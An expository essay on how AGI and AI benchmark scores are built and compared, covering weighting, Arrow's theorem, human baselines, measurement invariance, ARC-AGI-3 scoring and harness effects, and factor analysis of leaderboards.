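| Geometric mean, zeros left as zeros | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 0 | 50 |

X overtakes GPT-5 if the weight on memory storage rises from 10% to more than about 11.5%, with the other nine domains sharing the rest equally. Lowering *p* from 1 to 0.9 while keeping the weights equal has the same effect. Reynolds and Fourati both doubt that a system without memory storage is generally intelligent, yet GPT-5 leads X by 8 points under Reynolds's illustrative weights and trails it by more than 30 under Fourati's averaged score.

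Changing the weights hardly moves X's total, because a weighted average always lies between a system's lowest and highest scores. For X those are 50% and 70%, and for GPT-5 they are 0% and 100%. Disagreement about weights therefore matters most for systems with uneven scores, and the AI systems in the table are very uneven. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with seven cognitive categories, also found real models with similar totals but different profiles.

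Changing how scores are averaged can also change the ranking of real models. Fourati lists the results of four models from late 2025 on seventeen benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3 to 39.7. Most of the reversal comes from a single test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2. That weakness would be crippling for someone who wants an AI to operate office software, but might go unnoticed by someone who wants answers to science questions.

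In the same list, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.1 on sixteen of the seventeen benchmarks. It doesn't strictly dominate, because it scores 76.2 to GPT-5.1's 76.3 on the remaining one, a coding test. If the other sixteen shared the rest of the weight equally, the coding test would need more than 99% of the total for GPT-5.1 to have the higher weighted average. A strict test of dominance can fail because of a difference too small to matter, so it helps to calculate how extreme the weights would have to be to reverse an order.

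### Benchmarks as elections

If percentages are hard to add up, we could discard them and use only the order in which each task ranks the systems. This turns a benchmark into an election. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, which lets them apply a famous result about voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

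- **No dictator.** No single task decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tasks.
- **Unanimity.** If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank A against B, and not on where they place other models.
- **Universality.** The rule produces a consistent ranking for any combination of task rankings.

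Benchmarks that use rankings usually do not satisfy independence. A common rule scores each model by the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tasks. Their order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks, and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Then a fourth model is added. It beats model 1 on three tasks and model 2 on none, so model 1 now has 16 wins and model 2 has 19. Model 2 now leads, although the order of models 1 and 2 has not changed on any task.

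The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity together on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one history subject, Claude 3 Opus ranked two places above GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 moved ahead when they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. A company could in principle raise its own model's rank by entering a weak model that beats a rival on one of the measures.

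Ranking each pair of systems by majority vote among the measures avoids this problem but can produce a circle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen 1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen 1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. No ranking from best to worst can agree with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 subjects.

A consistent ranking is still sometimes possible, because Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, while real measures follow patterns. A majority vote among the measures gives a consistent order if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. For example, the fastest models might be at one end of the line and the most accurate at the other. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko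 and colleagues examined, the rankings had this structure in all 57 subjects. Testers can therefore check whether a consistent ranking exists for a particular set of systems.

Trivial changes are likely to alter the overall ranking in an AGI standard, because the standard is supposed to cover very different abilities. Zhang and Hardt compared eighteen benchmarks and found that the more the tasks disagreed about the order of models, the more easily a trivial change could alter the overall ranking. Repeating one task many times would make a benchmark perfectly stable, but it wouldn't test generality. This trade-off between diversity and stability is a pattern in existing benchmarks, not a theorem, so a better design might avoid it, although none of the eighteen did.

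### What kind of number a score is

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to averages, because an average uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) draws the same distinction in economics, between Arrow's work on combining preference rankings and Amartya Sen's on combining numerical utilities. Using the sizes helps only if they are meaningful and comparable across domains.

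An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, like temperature in degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, like length. An average is meaningful only on an interval or ratio scale.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) shows how easily designers can overlook this. It rates a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, describes the ratings as ordinal, and averages them. Suppose system A gets the middle rating in all four cognitive domains, while system B gets one top rating, one middle rating and two zeros. A leads by 0.5 to 0.375. But on an ordinal scale, the middle rating could lie anywhere between the other two. If we set it at 0.2 instead of 0.5, B leads by 0.3 to 0.2 with no change in either system's performance.

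The same measure gives half its total weight to sensing and movement. A system with full marks for thinking and none for movement would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so they could give that system 100%.

Percentage scores may not form an interval scale, because equal gains can require very different amounts of progress. Ten more points in reading might take a developer a week, while ten more in memory storage might take a scientific breakthrough. Zhang and Hardt note that an average then rewards improvement on easy tasks more than on hard ones. The spread of scores on a task also affects how much that task influences the average, even when the nominal weights are equal. Suppose two tasks each have a weight of 50%, and model A beats model B by 10 points on the first but loses by 6 on the second, so A leads on average. If someone accidentally replaces half of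 the first task's answer key with random answers, A's lead on that task shrinks to about 5 points and B moves ahead overall, although both tasks still rank the models as they did before.

The geometric mean avoids part of this problem. It ranks systems in the same order even if every system's score on one task is doubled, so people don't have to agree about units. But it requires a true zero, which is why Fourati's floor caused so much trouble. GPT-5 scored 0% for memory storage because it passed none of the tests, but it may still have some ability to store memories.

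Adding up domain scores requires both a list of weights and an exchange rate, which sets how much reasoning is worth a point of speed. Converting different qualities into amounts on one scale is called commensuration. The exchange rate can't be determined from test results alone.

### Publishing the rule

A defender of AGI scores can fairly reply that any total score needs a rule for combining domains. A buyer choosing between GPT-5 and system X has to weigh memory against mathematics, and a published formula at least weighs them the same way for every system. Readers who dislike the formula can replace it.

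Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, produced by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Knowledge work and coding therefore make up half of the index, though neither is a domain in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Within the general category, accuracy on factual questions counts for 10% of the whole index and not making up answers counts for 5%, so the firm has taken a view on how bad guessing is.

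The index also mixes compensatory and strict rules. A high coding score can offset a low science score, but a coding task scores zero if the solution fails any essential check, and an office task scores zero if the model breaks a safety restriction. One component, worth 15%, uses Elo ratings, which depend on wins and losses against other competitors. Combining these ratings with percentages of tasks passed requires another rule for converting one scale to the other.

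Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, so anyone with the nine component scores can reweight them and compute a different total. Rerunning the tests is harder because the firm marks five of the nine as private. Other indices use weights fitted to the data rather than chosen in advance.

Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight total next to a range of totals under other weights. He treats a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of an uneven profile in which the choice of weights matters, and he regards equal weights as harmless if the difference is less than 5. GPT-5's totals of 57% and 64% differ by 7 points, which is between the two thresholds. However, his check covers only one system at a time, and a small change in a total can still reverse a close comparison, such as the one between GPT-5 and X, which are only a point apart under equal weights.

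The defender's reply also assumes that readers have the domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues provide theirs and advise others to report the whole profile because the total can mislead. Someone who saw only totals of 57% and 56% could not reweight the scores or know that the higher-scoring system was unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

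## The human yardstick and the conditions of testing

Most AGI standards define full marks by comparison with humans, so they have to specify which humans. They also have to specify what the system may remember, which tools it may use and how much it may spend during the test. Changing any of these can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the model.

### Which people to compare with

Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults on a task, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. The comparison group depends on the task. For written English, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, a "well-educated adult", for every task. They look for abilities that such people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all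 educated people.

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability. They restrict it by age and education because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

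A bookkeeper who left school at 18 belongs in this sample. Morris and colleagues would presumably count her as skilled at accounts but not at drafting contracts, and it is unclear whether she is a "well-educated adult".

Whether a system passes can depend on which group of people it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 adults take a test on understanding contracts, and a system scores 70 out of 100. All the adults who work with contracts also have degrees.

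| Comparison group | People | Number scoring below 70 | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 685 | 69 |
| Finished upper secondary school | 800 | 495 | 62 |
| Have a university degree | 300 | 120 | 40 |
| Work with contracts | 50 | 5 | 10 |

If the system has to beat the median of the comparison group, it passes against all adults and against everyone who finished school, but fails against graduates (one reading of "well-educated") and against people who work with contracts. Someone trying to understand a tenancy agreement may only want to know whether the system understands it better than an ordinary adult would, while a law firm would compare the system with its own staff.

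Changing the comparison group can't reverse the order of two systems on a single test, because a score of 80 beats at least as many people as a score of 70 in any group. But it can reverse their order when percentiles are averaged across tests. Suppose system A scores 80 for reasoning and 70 for memory, and system B does the reverse. If 30% of the group have reasoning scores between 70 and 80 but only 10% have memory scores in that range, A's average percentile is 10 points higher than B's. If the figures are 5% and 25% instead, B's is 10 points higher. The choice of group therefore works like a hidden set of weights, even if the standard's designers weight every domain equally.

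### DeepMind's three stages

Burnell and colleagues think that earlier standards, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many unpublished tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
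2. Give the same tasks to the human sample, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. Calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues announced the framework together with a contest offering $200,000 in prizes for missing tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

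They expect a system that falls below the human median in any of the ten faculties to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median in all ten to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

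Most people would not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be only one in eleven. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that meets this standard as matching at least half the sample, but that is true only of each faculty taken separately. Using the standard as the threshold for "human-level" AI would require a system to have much more uniform abilities than a typical human.

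There may be good reasons to require evenly strong abilities. A company that plans to run thousands of copies of one system can't use one copy's strengths to make up for another's weaknesses, as it could with a varied staff. But this reason depends on how people will use AI. Somebody who wants to know whether a machine has a mind like ours could reasonably accept uneven abilities, since most people have them.

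### The culture in the questions

A test for educated adults needs questions they can answer, but schools teach different things in different countries. Hendrycks and colleagues include "Who's the president of the United States?" and a question on the goals of the Civil Rights Movement in the 1950s. They also test English punctuation, usage and spelling. Other examples concern the Congress of Vienna and Iran's Guardian Council. But US history and European history each have their own heading, while the example under "World History" is the end of the Cold War.

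A well-educated adult in Jakarta might miss several of these questions but know a great deal about Sukarno. The same could be true of a system trained mainly on Indonesian text. History and culture are worth two points each out of 100, so a system that knew nothing of either would lose at most four points on them, plus any it lost on English usage. That is small compared with the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it would be enough to reverse a comparison between two systems a point apart.

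Probably no one on the team thinks general intelligence requires familiarity with American politics. The questions look more like what Alexandrova calls inattention. Examiners could substitute local questions in each country, but then someone would have to show that the different tests were equally hard.

Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring mastery of at least one language, which needn't be English. Command of further languages counts towards a system's memory for facts. The ARC Prize Foundation goes further. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its puzzle games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose.

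This removes most of the culture from the questions, but also nearly everything that people learn at school. That suits Chollet, who wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. A newspaper choosing a research assistant would need to test some of that school knowledge too.

### Whether people and machines are taking the same test

A well-chosen sample doesn't help if a test measures one thing in people and another in machines. Psychologists have the same worry when they compare, say, native and non-native speakers of a language. The condition they need is measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply to language models. In a simple form, it is

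P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

Here X is the response to a question, x is any particular response, θ is the ability being measured, and g is the group, either human or machine. The equation means that once we know a test taker's ability, also knowing the group doesn't help us predict the answer.

Language models take in text as chunks, not as separate letters, and Burnell and colleagues cite their trouble with spelling as a sign that this process loses information. Counting how many times a letter occurs in a word may therefore be harder for a model than for a person with the same command of language. A question may also be easier for the model if it appeared in the training data.

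To test for invariance, researchers can model each score as

score = α + λθ + error

where α is the starting level for that question and λ, the factor loading, is how strongly the score rises with ability. They estimate both numbers separately for each group and check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Suppose people's expected score on a task is 4 + 0.5θ, while models' is 1 + 0.5θ. A person and a model who both have an ability of 6 would score 7 and 4. Someone who read the model's 4 as if a person had earned it would conclude that its ability was 0. Because λ is the same in both groups, the task still separates strong models from weak ones, but it can't be used to compare models with people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) accordingly treats such comparisons as uninterpretable until researchers have shown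 that the starting levels match too, or, for answers in ordered categories, the thresholds between them.

This is hard to do with AI for two reasons. First, if every question were harder for machines by the same amount, the results would look the same as if machines had less ability, so researchers need some "anchor" questions that they trust to work alike for humans and machines. Second, it is unclear what counts as a sample of machines, because many of the thousands of models are variants of one another, and running one model on a test a thousand times does not produce a thousand test takers.

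Personality questionnaires provide some of the most direct evidence, and it is discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four language models imitated people from demographic descriptions and filled in a 44-item questionnaire. For every pair of models, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings.

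These results concern personality, so they don't show that a reasoning test would fail in the same way, but tests of ability also give some reason for concern. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined how language models answer the same questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions were significantly easier or harder than in English after allowing for the models' overall ability. On MMLU, the average was 32%, and for Swahili it was 69%. Shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel out in a total score, but a model's score on a mathematics test clearly depends on more than its mathematical ability.

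That research compares languages, but *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares people with models by checking whether both find the same questions hard. It concludes that none of the 18 models tested was reliable enough to replace pupils when exam writers try out new questions. Better models aren't necessarily more like people in this respect, since *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that smaller models sometimes resemble people more closely than larger ones do. These comparisons aren't a full test of invariance, but they make it risky to assume that the same questions measure the same ability in people and models.

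Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and instead develop tests for AI. That goes too far if the only question is how well a system does a particular job. A hospital can give the same thousand X-rays to a system and its radiologists and count the mistakes, whether or not the two use the same ability. The hospital needs invariance, or some other evidence, only if it wants to claim that the system has a radiologist's understanding and will therefore cope with X-rays unlike those in the test. DeepMind's profiles also need such evidence, because "better at reasoning than 62% of adults" is a claim about an ability.

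### Scoring a machine against human players

ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of these problems by comparing behaviour instead of an underlying ability. It counts the actions a player needs to finish each level of an unfamiliar game. According to *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, the score for a completed level is

the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system can't use unusually efficient play on early levels to make up for levels it never finishes.

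ARC Prize squared the ratio to separate systems that are nearly as efficient as people from those that waste many moves. The squaring can also change which system scores higher. Suppose system A finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline, while system B matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. A scores 25% and B scores 40%, though somebody who needs all five levels finished would want A. Without the square, A would score 50% and B would still score 40%.

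The baseline is also more demanding than "human" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that every person can. For each level, *h* is the action count of the upper-median performer among only those who completed it, such as the third best of five.

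OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making people look less impressive, but we should expect a figure well below 100% because the scoring rule gives zero for unfinished levels and squares the penalty for inefficiency. An AI that scored 48% could be called average for a human or less than half as good as one, depending on whether we compare it with everyone who tried or only with those who succeeded.

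### One model with two harnesses

The human testers could remember their thinking from a few moves earlier, but whether a language model can do so depends on the harness. When OpenAI investigated the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it found that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

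OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September, on an unpublished set of games. Its standard harness let Astra carry forward any notes it wrote. The adapter for OpenAI's models preserved the model's private reasoning and used compaction. The table gives the scores at every level of reasoning effort and the points the adapter added.

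| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, with runs costing between about $17,000 and $23,000, against $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The harness also changed which setting scored higher. On the standard harness, Astra scored almost 18 points more with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With the adapter, that lead disappeared and low effort was 1.3 points ahead, a gap small enough to be chance.

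Comparing scores across the two harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. The Next Web reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits doing so itself. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* still lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column as 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2, without naming the harness used for any of them. Astra was a large advance either way, but about 37 points of its 92-point lead over Sol came from changing the harness.

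### A uniform harness or each system at its best

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Differences in scores should therefore come from the models and not from the engineers who prepared them for the test. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI ought to be able to manage under these conditions.

Its strongest evidence concerns harnesses that people had built specifically for the games. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with it. On another, it scored 0% both ways. The harness contained its builders' understanding of some games, which didn't help on others. This is a good reason to exclude hand-built strategies, but not OpenAI's adapter, which contains nothing about the games and uses settings that any developer can turn on for other work.

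OpenAI argues that the uniform harness tests its models under conditions they weren't trained for. The models learn to solve long problems with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way. Giving every model the same interface can then favour one that happens to suit it, such as a model that writes unusually good notes. On this view, a fair comparison requires the same task for every model but not the same interface.

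On the other hand, if each company chooses its own conditions, the best-funded one can try many settings and publish the most flattering result. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its standardised approach, which excludes provider-specific settings, is meant to keep comparisons fair. Since September it has committed to publishing results from both the standard harness and the adapter, and to labelling them. It says the standard harness tests how models compare under the same interface, while the adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

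Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the product. Even if they could, testing the model alone wouldn't represent what people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain is also made up of different but connected systems.

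The history of AI supports the view that the boundary between a model and what is added to it is hard to draw. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that outsiders first got GPT-3 to reason step by step through prompting. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A tester who insisted on testing the model without additions would have excluded this technique with GPT-3 but included it with o1, though it served much the same purpose in both.

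Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if intelligence belongs to the whole system, a model becomes more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some people will accept this because they care only about what the model and harness can do together. But for someone who wants to know which laboratory has trained the more capable model, this approach wrongly credits the model with gains that came from the harness.

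The choice also affects what a buyer can infer from a score. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a result for one system doesn't automatically carry over to another that contains the same model. If a company builds a product on Astra without the two settings, the evidence it has is from the 62.7% run, not the 99.9% run.

### Tools, time and money

Some tools change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures search ability instead if the system can look the events up on the internet. They recommend giving the human sample whatever tools the system has, but the same tools may help one more than the other. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle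 combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tool, and most members of the public would have gained little from it because they can't program.

ARC-AGI-3 scores do not account for thinking time or computing cost. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, because only moves that affect the game count. ARC Prize calls this an "opinionated decision". Counting moves rewards a system for learning from few attempts and allows a direct comparison with people. Astra, at maximum effort and with the adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

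The result looks different in dollars. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the set of 55 games, or about $342 per game, nearly 27 times as much as a person. But ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for a tester's time and willingness to take part. If we count only the price of electricity equal to the energy the tester's brain uses, a human attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent. This changes the human figure by a factor of about 19,000, even though the same people are playing the same games.

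Speed causes a similar disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one of their ten domains. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it but don't make it a faculty, because a system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. A faster chip would therefore raise a system's AGI score under the first standard but leave its cognitive profile unchanged under the second. Burnell and colleagues note that an accurate warning is useless to a self-driving car if it arrives too late, whatever the cause of the delay.

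### Goals and conventions among these choices

Some of these decisions don't depend on what people want from AI. ARC Prize tested ten people on each game, but it could have tested twelve. It capped a level's score at 1.15 so that one accidental shortcut couldn't distort the average, and 1.2 would have worked too. Someone who disagreed with ARC Prize about the aims of AI research would have no particular reason to object to either number. The same is true of setting a threshold at the 50th percentile instead of the 52nd.

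The choice between the 50th percentile and the 99th depends on the evaluator's goal. A trade union worried about redundancies needs to know when a system can do the work of an ordinary employee, because a warning that comes only when it equals the best in the profession is too late. A charity looking for new antibiotics may have no use for a system that only matches an ordinary chemist. For the same reason, the choice between skilled workers and adults in general as the comparison group usually expresses a goal, even when the designers present it as a technical question about sampling.

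ARC Prize gives a statistical reason for squaring the ratio of actions, but the choice also depends on a judgment that efficient and wasteful play should be distinguished so sharply. That judgment follows from Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning. People who value persistence, or who can tolerate a few extra moves, could score the same records of play without squaring the ratio.

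The choice of harness depends on what the tester wants to find out. It makes sense to give every model the same interface when testing which one copes best with an unfamiliar interface, and to use each product as its maker intended when testing which will do best for a customer. Both are factual questions, and people with opposed goals can accept both answers. Their goals affect the comparison when somebody has to choose one answer for a headline or a contract. A company whose model scores 62.7% one way and 99.9% the other will obviously prefer the higher score.

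## Whether rankings survive a change of benchmark

Changing the tasks or weights can reverse a ranking only if the systems have different strengths. If the same systems led on almost every test, the choice of tests would hardly affect the ranking, and people with opposed goals could share it. By 2026, researchers had enough published scores to study whether real benchmarks agree this closely.

### How closely benchmarks agree

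The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order. If *n* models take two benchmarks, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a coding test and B, A, C, E, D on a law test. Four models each move by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. The tests agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of models, but they disagree about which model is best.

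Real benchmarks rank systems in much the same order. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tests every model in the same harness. The snapshot gave usable data on twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Among the 96 configurations with all twelve scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

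If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order. The chance for a particular pair depends on the gap between them: a model that leads by two standard deviations on one benchmark has about a 97% chance of leading on the other, but only a 54% chance if it leads by a tenth of a standard deviation. A benchmark can therefore be an almost perfect guide to how a model from 2023 and one from 2026 would rank on a different test, but a poor guide to how this month's two best models would rank.

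### One factor or several

Factor analysis is a way to estimate a few unobserved dimensions that could account for the correlations. Zhu extracted three such factors, and the strongest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it is stronger than one produced by random data of the same size. Only one factor met that rule, and the work benchmarks formed no factor of their own.

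Finding a dominant factor adds little evidence beyond the correlations themselves. If every pair of twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79, a single weighted total could capture 81% of the variance in their scores, whatever had caused the correlations. Zhu found that the best such total captured 79.4%.

Zhu also ran a prediction test, with a different result. He left out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, and the three factors also predicted most of the academic benchmarks better. However, this advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the single index did better. Zhu concludes that one number captures most of what distinguishes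 the models, but leaderboards should still report the benchmarks separately.

The number of abilities researchers find also depends on their methods and data. Zhu notes that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks, while Aviya Maimon and colleagues, who used a more generous rule for counting factors, found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. These counts are a poor basis for deciding how many domains an AGI standard should have.

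### Size and release date

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size (the number of adjustable values in it). Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on different tasks will correlate strongly in any collection that mixes small and large models. According to Zhu, Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After he removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

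Companies now seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. When Zhu counted each model only once instead of once per effort setting, the share fell by 24 points.

For example, suppose a school's pupils are aged 6 to 16 and all take French and swimming. Their scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly, because older pupils have had more lessons in both. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation might be weak. Buyers usually choose between models of the same "age", so the correlation across all models overstates how much they can ignore the choice of benchmark. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models released at about the same time. But some agreement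 remained in both studies after the adjustments, so size and date don't explain all of it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A correlation can be calculated only for models that took the same tests, and developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Anson Ho and colleagues described the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

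score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's ability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs for an expected score of 50%.
- α is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch AI calls its slope. It sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level.

Psychologists call this a two-parameter model because each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, or slope. In an exam, the formula gives a pupil's chance of answering one question correctly, but Epoch AI applies it to the score on a whole benchmark. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

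The index can compare models that share no test if other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's ability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore about 28 points ahead of the old one.

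This calculation assumes that the hard benchmark differs from the easy one only in difficulty. If the linking model's developer had trained it more on the hard benchmark's type of task, it might have scored 50% there, and the estimated gap between the two models being compared would have halved even though neither had changed. The real index has many links, so one unusual model has little effect. But if most developers gave their models the same extra training, the effect would not average out.

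The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Unlike the choice of a reference machine for universal intelligence, this convention can't change the order of any two models.

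Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the shape of the curve in the formula. Stretching the top of the scale and adjusting the curve to match would fit the same scores equally well, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

### What the current scores mean

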